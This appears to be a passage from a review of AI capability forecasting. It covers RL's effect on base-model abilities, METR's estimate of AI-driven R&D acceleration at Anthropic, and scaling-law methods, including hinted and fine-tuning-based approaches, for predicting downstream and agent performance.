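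Whether the base model already "had" the skill for problem C depends on how many attempts you allow. With 100,000 attempts, it would have a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once. A language model gives every token some probability, however tiny, so the base model can already write any text if the number of attempts is unlimited. A sceptical argument presented in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) overlooks this when it concludes that reinforcement learning can't expand what a model can do because it never introduces tokens outside the base model's existing distribution. It is more useful to ask whether the number of attempts needed is practical. Allowing very many attempts also makes lucky guesses more common, especially when the answer is a short number.

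Reinforcement learning has trouble teaching a model to solve problems like C directly. In a common version of the method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training favours the ones that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from the group. With groups of 16 and a 0.001% chance of success per attempt, only about one group in 6,000 would contain a success. The model has to learn to solve such problems indirectly, for example by practising on easier problems that need some of the same steps.

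*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tests a way around this. Its method finds problems at the edge of what the model can do, and a teacher gives guidance on a few of them so that some attempts begin to succeed. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning alone. Some of the gain must come from the teacher, however, because its guidance supplied the new approach, which reinforcement learning then trained the model to use reliably.

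For agents, whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can do seems to depend on the task. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with imitation of expert examples as ways to train a 7-billion-parameter model to search for information. Reinforcement learning did not change which pure reasoning problems the model could solve, which matches what Yue and colleagues found. On tasks where the second search depends on the results of the first, the model could solve a net four more problems after reinforcement learning and four fewer after imitation training. These are small numbers from one model searching collections of ten paragraphs. Still, the proposed explanation is plausible: the base model occasionally combines two searches in the right way, and reinforcement learning makes that combination common.

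*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* provides evidence for both sides. The model solved the 29 maths problems described earlier after reinforcement learning, but the base model could already solve all of them within 64 attempts. The problems come from GSM8K, public since 2021, so the base model may have seen some of them before. Much of the improvement from short training came from putting answers in the required format. But after 2,000 more steps of training, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% even under lenient scoring, which the experimenters regard as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

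By early 2026, the survey described a rough consensus that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and may produce new behaviour near that limit. This view fits the 2026 experiments well, but nearly all the evidence comes from small open models with modest amounts of training. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can repeat the comparison on Mythos Preview or Astra, because neither company has released its base model.

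### Tracing faster progress at Anthropic

In late 2026 METR tried to explain why Anthropic's models were improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half people working full time, reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

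METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own index of general ability, which began rising faster with Mythos Preview. METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

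When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier models scored below their true ability, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the first is right, part of the apparent acceleration comes from underestimating the earlier models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly the old rate plus 80% of the measured increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

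An alternative is that Anthropic made a single jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this was a defensible reading of the public models, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. A combination of a jump and faster growth remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well.

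The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a stronger objection in a page of comments, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and nobody credited coding agents for that, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models didn't show a similar speedup until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

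This is a good explanation of why the acceleration began, and METR partly agrees, since it also thinks causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR credits AI mainly for progress still being fast a year later. Public data can't settle whether that's right, because either a lasting benefit from reinforcement learning or steady help from AI would produce a steeper line. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, along with other parts of its report.

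Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to be helping Anthropic's researchers to double the rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four while compute still adds one, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. But researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress grows only as the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the initial requirement at roughly four to nine times the labour, and suggests that it may now be about ten times, since the easiest ideas get used up faster.

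Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure of ten. However, Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) judged an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

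Repeating the trial inside Anthropic would be a much better test than a survey. Some researchers would work with current models and others without them, and METR could compare how much each group achieved. But METR reported in February 2026 that this design has become difficult to use even with ordinary programmers, partly because many now avoid doing tasks without AI. The comparison would also miss any benefit that researchers without AI got from their colleagues' use of it.

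For now, outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgement. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic says it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR took no payment for the work, and it disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

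Future models should help separate the two explanations. If large-scale reinforcement learning gave Anthropic a single lasting boost, its index should keep rising at about the present rate. If the boost comes mostly from AI doing research, the rate should increase as the models improve, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly.

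## Forecasting a large model from smaller ones

Training a large model costs too much to do twice, so developers try to predict its abilities from small models trained in the same way. The basic scaling law predicts the large model's loss. To predict its score on an actual task, known as downstream accuracy, developers also need to know how loss relates to the share of right answers.

### The two-step method

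*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear version of the usual method. The developer first trains small models of several sizes on different amounts of text and measures each one's task loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The developer then fits the fuller scaling law, which has separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D), to task loss instead of loss on ordinary text.

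The second step fits accuracy to task loss with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and k sets how steep the curve is. The S shape makes sense because accuracy stays at the guessing level for weak models, which have high loss, and levels off near 100% for strong ones, which have low loss. To make a forecast, the developer puts the large model's N and D into the scaling law and the resulting loss into the S-curve.

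The following example uses invented numbers and the simpler scaling law, whose only input is training compute. Suppose a developer tests three small models on four-option questions and wants a forecast for a model trained with 100 times the compute of the largest one.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.300 | 26% |
| 10^21 | 1.140 | 31% |
| 10^22 | 1.012 | 43% |
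| 10^24 (forecast) | 0.828 | 75% |

With an irreducible loss of 0.5, the removable part of the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.64 to 0.512, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by a fifth. Two more tenfold increases bring it down to 0.328 and the total loss to 0.828. The three accuracies lie on an S-curve with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 10 and L₀ = 0.9, which gives an accuracy of 75% at a loss of 0.828. If the forecast loss were 3% too high or too low, the predicted accuracy would be 71% or 79%, because the large model is on the steep part of the curve.

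Bhagia and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model. They fitted the formulas to 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which together used less than 1% of the compute of the two large ones. On four of eight multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, the forecasts for both large models were within two percentage points of the actual scores. The average error across all eight tests was about four points. When they skipped the loss step and fitted accuracy directly to N and D, the average error was more than 30 points.

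The conditions suited the method. The small and large models had the same architecture and were trained on the same mixture of text, and the large ones had not yet been post-trained. Bhagia and colleagues left out two tests whose results were too noisy. They also took a model's answer to be the option whose text it assigned the highest probability, because models usually can't answer by naming a letter until they have several billion parameters.

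Even so, forecasts for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, were about 17% too low. A developer could have anticipated some of these errors, because forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model tended to be worse on tests where a small model's loss fluctuated more between its last saved copies (a correlation of 0.82).

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known success is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that training, and the prediction was very accurate.

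OpenAI also made forecasts for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It skipped the loss step and fitted the pass rate, the chance that an attempt at a problem succeeds, directly to compute:

−mean(ln(pass rate)) = B·C^(−β)

The mean is over a group of problems, and B and β are positive constants. OpenAI's fit worked better than Bhagia and colleagues' direct fit to accuracy, probably because OpenAI used the logarithm of the pass rate. If the pass rate follows p^L, its negative logarithm is L times the loss per token, so OpenAI was extrapolating a quantity that behaves much like loss.

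OpenAI recorded these forecasts before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well small models did on them. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

A forecast of the mean logarithm of the pass rate doesn't determine the average pass rate, which is the score people usually quote. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has the same mean logarithm as a model that solves both 30% of the time, but the first model's average is 50% and the second's is 30%. The formula also can't use a pass rate of zero, so OpenAI fitted it only to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. Forecasting skills that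 small models never show requires another approach, such as the one in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026).

The report also describes a case where extrapolation failed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, even when a good bet lost or a bad one won. Larger models had been doing worse at it than smaller ones, so anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did much better.

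### Why loss doesn't determine accuracy

Rylan Schaeffer, who led the work on emergent abilities as a mirage, studied the problem again with other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They found that forecasts often fail at the step from task loss to accuracy, because accuracy also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option of a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If nearly all of the 0.6 goes to one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. Task loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the 0.4.

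They followed individual questions through each stage of scoring to measure how much predictability was lost, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. After they rescaled the probabilities of the listed options to add up to one, which makes the score depend on the wrong options too, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further, and using the Brier score instead did not restore it.

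A larger test doesn't solve this problem. A model gets a question right only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than every wrong one, so the average probability of wrong options over many questions is little help. The probability of wrong options also tends to rise with compute, perhaps because better models are better at recognising what a plausible answer looks like. Forecasting each wrong option on each question separately would be difficult, because for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

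A simpler fix is to forecast a loss that accounts for the wrong answer options, but this can make forecasts worse. When Bhagia and colleagues tried it, the error of their MMLU forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.3% to 18.3%. For ARC-Challenge, using loss on ordinary web text instead of task loss cut the error from 16.9% to 1.4%. The best loss thus differs from test to test, and it is much easier to pick once the large model exists.

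### How often the trend is regular

Accuracy on a task does not always follow a trend that a forecaster can use. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose steeply.

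The figure of 39% is partly a matter of judgement, because "close" has no numerical cut-off. It is also slightly unfair to the two-step method, because tasks that stay low and then rise steeply count as irregular even though an S-curve describes them well. But an S-curve that fits after the fact is less useful to someone whose small models are all on the flat part, where many different S-curves fit equally well.

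Changing the text used to measure loss can reverse a conclusion about which training text is better. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on a broader collection called RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked like the better training text when Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured loss on computer code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons.

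The details of a test also affect whether a trend appears. A second project trained models on some of the same text and used ten of the same tasks. Its scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend, while those from Gadre and colleagues rose and fell. The two projects differed in the models' architecture, the prompts and the number of answer options. On another task, BoolQ, the second project's scores seemed to have no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses for one to be visible.

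Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss got about the same scores, but they trained all their models on the same text, so these results don't contradict theirs. Even with the same training text, though, models with the same loss may not get similar scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models with nearly identical loss still differed substantially on tasks.

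Another response is to stop assuming that accuracy follows any particular curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extend a model's accuracy curve from the scores observed so far and the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped scaling laws. But it needs the early part of the curve as input, so it is better suited to a training run already under way than to one a developer is still planning.

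### Forecasting from other developers' models

Few people outside large companies can afford to train a series of models for a forecast. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses 77 models that others had already released. But the same amount of compute produces more ability in some model families than in others, so compute alone predicts ability poorly across families.

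They got around this with principal component analysis, which replaces a table of correlated scores with a few new ones, each a weighted sum of the originals. The first new score captures as much of the variation between models as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. On eight standard benchmarks, the first new score accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first is close to a general average, the second gives more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.

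If S stands for a model's scores on these components, the method assumes that

S = θ·log C + ν
score on a new task = σ(w·S + v)

The constants θ and ν differ between model families, while w and v depend only on the task. Families therefore differ in how much general ability they gain from the same amount of compute, but models with the same general ability get the same score on the new task, whatever their family.

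One component can account for so much of the variation because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. If every pair of eight standardised benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would account for (1 + 7r)/8 of the variation, so a correlation of 0.77 would give about 80%. The choice of models helps produce such high correlations, because the 77 models range from tiny to very large and more training compute improves nearly all scores. Among models of similar size, differences between mathematical ability and general knowledge would probably account for more of the variation.

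Ruan and colleagues used the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. For the two tasks that didn't involve arithmetic, they fitted the curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and tested them on 30 larger ones. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that, since many of the 47 could already do the arithmetic. The forecasts were good, and much better than those based on compute alone. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas, then tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with similar success. This is strong evidence that a skill can seem to appear suddenly in one family of five models and still be predictable from data on dozens of models.

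Their evidence on agents is thinner. They used weaker models to predict GPT-4's results on two agent benchmarks and Claude 2's results on one of them, so the test covers only two models. Because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's compute, the method also used the model's actual scores on the simpler benchmarks. It therefore inferred one ability of an existing model from its other abilities. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, one would first have to predict its scores on the simpler benchmarks, and any error in those predictions would carry over to the forecast.

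### Forecasting the best score after post-training

All these methods struggle with post-training, which can change a score greatly without adding much compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, sidestep it by asking what the best post-trained models achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used results from about 5,000 models on public leaderboards and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. On each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to have 98% of models below it:

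boundary = y₀ + H·σ(a + b·log₁₀ C)

The fitting method weights a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as a model equally far below it, which places the curve near the top of the data. The curve is not fitted to the single best score because one odd model could distort it. For example, a model with 1 billion parameters and "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next best model built from the same base scored 36%.

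For 10^24 FLOP, the curves give an attainable score of 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 56% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and 54% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark. To test whether the curves stay the same over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period of a few months and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 2%. The test covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so it doesn't show whether the curves extend to larger models.

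Knowing the compute also helped less than one might expect. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve was off by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

The main failure was in mathematics. In a separate analysis by model size, the attainable score on the hard MATH problems for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, in early 2026. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. The 54% figure for MATH at 10^24 FLOP was therefore badly out of date by the end of the same dataset, even allowing for some recent small models using more compute than that.

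Post-training probably explains the contrast between the two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, models that have only been pretrained already score close to the boundary, so post-training adds little and compute still predicts scores well. They score far below the boundary on MATH and IFEval, so a forecaster interested in reasoning skills would have to predict improvements in post-training as well as compute. Forecasts based on release dates are one attempt to capture both.

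### How small the small models can be

Forecasts would take much less compute if they could be made from tiny models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works for loss in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on a single chip, and checked the results on models of up to 268 million parameters. Earlier researchers had found scaling laws unreliable below about 100 million parameters.

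The main problem was hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how fast the parameters change. Trying 4 combinations of settings at each model size revealed no scaling law. With 16 combinations the law was still too noisy to estimate, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Gradually lowering the learning rate during training also cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%.

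Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four random combinations therefore gives about a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. If the small models are badly tuned and the large ones are not, the fitted curve has the wrong slope.

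Long extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the law several times to separate samples of 128 runs at each size. The curves were close together near the data but diverged further out, because each sample gave a very different estimate of the irreducible loss. The invented example from earlier has the same weakness. An irreducible loss of 0.4 instead of 0.5 would fit the three small models to within about 0.002, but it would lower the forecast loss at 10^24 FLOP by about 0.012, and the gap would keep growing with more compute.

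In their case study, this uncertainty affected the prediction of which of two transformer designs would be better for a large model. The designs differ in where they put the layers that rescale the network's internal values. One design, called pre-norm, was better at every size they tested, but the small runs don't show whether the two designs have the same irreducible loss. If they do, pre-norm stays ahead as the models grow, but if each design has its own, the fitted curves eventually cross and the other design wins.

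OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extrapolated much further, by a factor of 10,000 in compute, but it started from larger models and relied on years of work to make training predictable. The small-scale results also cover only loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues argue that models with equal loss have equal ability as long as the training text stays the same, so a researcher can use tiny models to choose between architectures without predicting any particular skill. They accept that this fails when the text changes, and developers usually change it between model generations.

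### Why agents are harder

Most of this evidence concerns short questions and models without tools. With agents, post-training matters more, and it can reverse the ranking that size would suggest. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) describes a model with 30 billion parameters given extra training on agent tasks. It averaged 48.9% on benchmarks of online research, ahead of two much larger models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (43.0%) and Kimi-K2 (29.6%). Among models trained with the same method, the score rose with size, from 20.4% at 1 billion parameters to 32.7% at 4 billion and 48.9% at 30 billion. A forecaster could have used that series to predict the score of a larger model trained the same way, but not to rank models that other companies had trained differently.

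This may also limit how far Ruan and colleagues' forecasts of agent performance still apply. They worked for models from 2023, before developers used much reinforcement learning to train models on agent tasks. Once a company trains a model directly on such tasks, its scores on simpler benchmarks probably predict its performance as an agent less well.

Long tasks magnify whatever error remains. Suppose a forecaster predicts that an agent will get 95% of steps right, give or take four percentage points, which is about the average error Bhagia and colleagues had on much simpler tests. If the agent can't correct its mistakes, the length of task it finishes half the time could be anywhere from 7 steps (at 91%) to 69 steps (at 99%). To narrow that range, the forecaster would need an accurate estimate of how often the agent fails at a step, which is harder to get when failures are rarer.

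Forecasts for agents can work when only one thing changes. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system in which several copies of an agent work on the same AI research problem. Its developers used Gemini 3.0 Pro to fit a formula for how performance grows with the number of copies. They then ran the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro with only one or two copies and predicted its performance with eight. The predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the results. However, predicting the effect of adding copies of an existing model is much easier than predicting what a larger model will be able to do.

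## Forecasting a skill while small models still score zero

The methods described so far extend a trend in scores, so they have little to extrapolate from when every small model scores zero. This is also when a new skill is most likely to surprise a developer. *Hinted Scaling Laws*, by van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford University, gives an example of how wrong a forecast can be in this situation. An S-curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on AIME, a school mathematics competition, predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would solve nearly every problem, but it solved 12%.

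Researchers have tried to detect small models' hidden progress by giving the models many more attempts, some training on the task, or part of the solution.

### Sampling until something succeeds

A model that scores zero on an ordinary test may still succeed once in many thousands of attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such rates in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, using a procedure they call PassUntil. For each question, the tester samples answers until r of them pass (usually 1 or 2) and estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples taken. The tester gives up after a set limit, such as 100,000 samples.

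Combining the formula p^L with a scaling law for the loss on each token gives

success rate = exp(−c·N^(−a))

where N is the number of parameters and c and a are positive constants. Suppose that −ln(success rate) falls by a fifth each time the model doubles in size, and that the smallest model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. The next six models then succeed 0.01%, 0.06%, 0.3%, 0.9%, 2% and 5% of the time. On a test of 100 questions with one attempt each, the first four models would probably all score zero, although the trend is regular throughout.

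Hu and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the scores of one with 2.4 billion. On the HumanEval programming problems, fitting a single curve to the whole test gave a forecast of 6.55%, and fitting a separate curve to each problem gave 5.987%. The actual score was 5.990%. Such a close match was partly luck, since the problem-by-problem forecast for a second series of models was about 3% too high on HumanEval and 19% too high on Emoji Movie, a task of naming films from emoji. The forecast also extrapolated only a short way, because the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest.

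The formula did worse on eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On three of them, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples. On the other five, improvement sped up as the models grew, which the formula rules out. Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of steps can't cause this speed-up if each step follows the formula, because the slowest-improving step increasingly limits the whole chain. They suggest that a network may contain several ways of solving a task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the network grows. A formula with two ways of solving the task fitted the data better, but it had more constants to adjust, and they concede that this is only a superficial test. If they are right, a forecast from small models can be much too low without warning, because the way that later takes over contributes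 almost nothing to the small models' scores.

PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide the small improvements it is meant to detect. For agents, the main obstacle is cost. *Hinted Scaling Laws* estimates that one attempt at AISI's simulated network attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, so 100,000 attempts would cost at least $300 million.

### Fine-tuning small models on the task

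Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to estimate the loss at which a skill will start to improve, using only models that haven't reached it yet. They treat the score as flat down to a threshold loss T and as a straight line after that:

score = B + A·max(T − loss, 0)

B is the score before the skill appears, and A sets how fast the score rises afterwards. Fine-tuning a model on the task raises T, so weaker models begin to succeed, and more fine-tuning examples raise it further. With D examples, and apart from the choice of letters, their formula for the threshold is

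T(D) = c + k·(ln D)^q

The forecaster fine-tunes small models on different amounts of data, fits the constants, and then sets D, the amount of data, to the few examples an ordinary prompt would contain. This gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning. The forecaster then uses a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach that loss.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to saved copies of OpenLLaMA 3B, an open model that did little or no better than guessing on four tests, and checked the forecasts against the 7B and 13B versions. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 nats of the true values. They then removed the strongest small models to find out how far ahead the method worked. On MMLU, it could predict the threshold using 4.3 times less compute than the skill required. The figure was 3.9 times for GSM8K, but only 2.3 times for a test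 of grammar and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA. OpenAI's HumanEval forecasts for GPT-4 covered a 1,000-fold difference in compute, but OpenAI started from models that already solved some of the problems.

An error of 0.1 nats can also greatly change a forecast for large models. Snell and colleagues made another forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which every Llama 2 model scored below 0.2%. They predicted that the skill would appear at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats could change the predicted size by a factor of two or three. Llama 2 has no larger version on which to check the prediction.

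The method predicts when a skill will start to improve, but not how quickly it will improve from there. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the network or brings out a skill that is already there. They warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Giving small models hints

A small model that can't solve a problem alone may be able to finish a solution that someone else has started. The Stanford researchers use this to turn one test into a series of easier ones, each with a hint level H. At H = 0 the test is unchanged. They give hints in three ways:

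- **Truncation:** the prompt includes the beginning of a worked solution, and H is the fraction shown.
- **Masking:** the prompt includes the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden, and H is the fraction left visible.
- **Logit mixing:** a stronger model, the teacher, helps to choose each token. Language models give every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, which they convert into a probability. The tester adds H times the teacher's logits to the small model's and samples from the result. H can exceed 1, and at very high values the teacher effectively writes the answer.

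For truncation and masking, the researchers first remove the final answer from the solution so that the model can't simply copy it. They then fit one formula to all the models and hint levels together:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁·C + β₂·H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or parameter count, so it rises by 1 with each tenfold increase. σ is the same S-shaped function as before. A and L are the S-curve's upper and lower limits. F is a floor, the small score that weak models get before the skill appears. Taking the maximum keeps the prediction at F until the curve rises above it. β₁ and β₂ set how much compute and hints help, and β₃ shifts the whole curve. To make a forecast, the researchers enter the large model's C and set H to 0.

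The formula works because hints and compute can substitute for each other. The following invented scores use β₁ = 1.5, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −35.55, with A = 1 and both L and F at zero:

| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 7% |
| 10^19 | 0.09% | 2% | 26% |
| 10^20 | 0.4% | 7% | 61% |
| 10^23 (forecast) | 26% | | |

Without hints, the three small models' scores would all be indistinguishable from zero on an ordinary test. But the model trained with 10^20 FLOP does as well with half a hint as the 10^18 model does with a full one, so half a hint improves the score as much as 100 times the compute, and a full hint as much as 10,000 times. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP should therefore score 26% without hints, as the 10^19 model does with a full one.

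The main real test used Delphi, a series of open models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The researchers used logit mixing, with a teacher that had the worked solution in its prompt. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, they forecast the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models' scores without the solution was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. This is the strongest result of its kind because the forecast covers a thousandfold increase in compute and starts from models that could barely do the task.

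The method also depended on careful measurement. The researchers trained three models with different random seeds at every level of compute except the highest and averaged their scores. Across nine forecasts, each starting from a different number of small models, the average error was 3.3 points. With only one seed at each level, it was 10.2 points, so random variation between training runs can make this method inaccurate too.

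Truncation and masking don't need a teacher, so the researchers could also test them on four families of post-trained models, using AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. They averaged the two methods' forecasts. Across all the model families, including Delphi, the median error of hinted forecasts was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for standard scaling laws. On Delphi, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low and truncation alone gave ones that were much too high, so the average did well partly because the errors cancelled out, which may not happen on a new task. The main results also leave out cases where even the largest model scored zero, so they provide little evidence of how often the method would predict a skill that then fails to appear.

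Hints that make a test easier help with forecasting only if better models can make more use of them than worse models can. If a tester gives models the right answers to 30% of the questions, every model that would otherwise score zero scores 30%, and the scores still don't distinguish the better models from the worse ones.

The researchers also tried the two-step method on Delphi. It failed because its second step had to fit an S-curve to scores that were nearly all zero. Adding results from other developers' stronger models solved this problem, but small errors in the predicted loss still caused large errors in the predicted accuracy. A company training the most capable model so far would also have no results from stronger models to add.

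### From base model to coding agent

*Hinted Scaling Laws* leaves long agent tasks to future work, but suggests that a hint could replay part of a successful run and let the model finish it. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia did this to choose which base model to post-train as a coding agent. Most base models can't operate an agent's tools. When the team ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, five solved nothing. The sixth solved 20%, but its post-trained version ranked only fourth of the six.

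They therefore replayed successful runs by leading agents and ran the task's tests after changes to the code, looking for the decisive step, the first one after which the tests pass. They showed each base model everything up to that step and took three measurements:

- the probability it gave to the successful action, adjusted for length
- how often it could pick that action out from three others that failed the tests
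- how often at least one of its own attempts to continue from there, up to 32 per task, passed the tests

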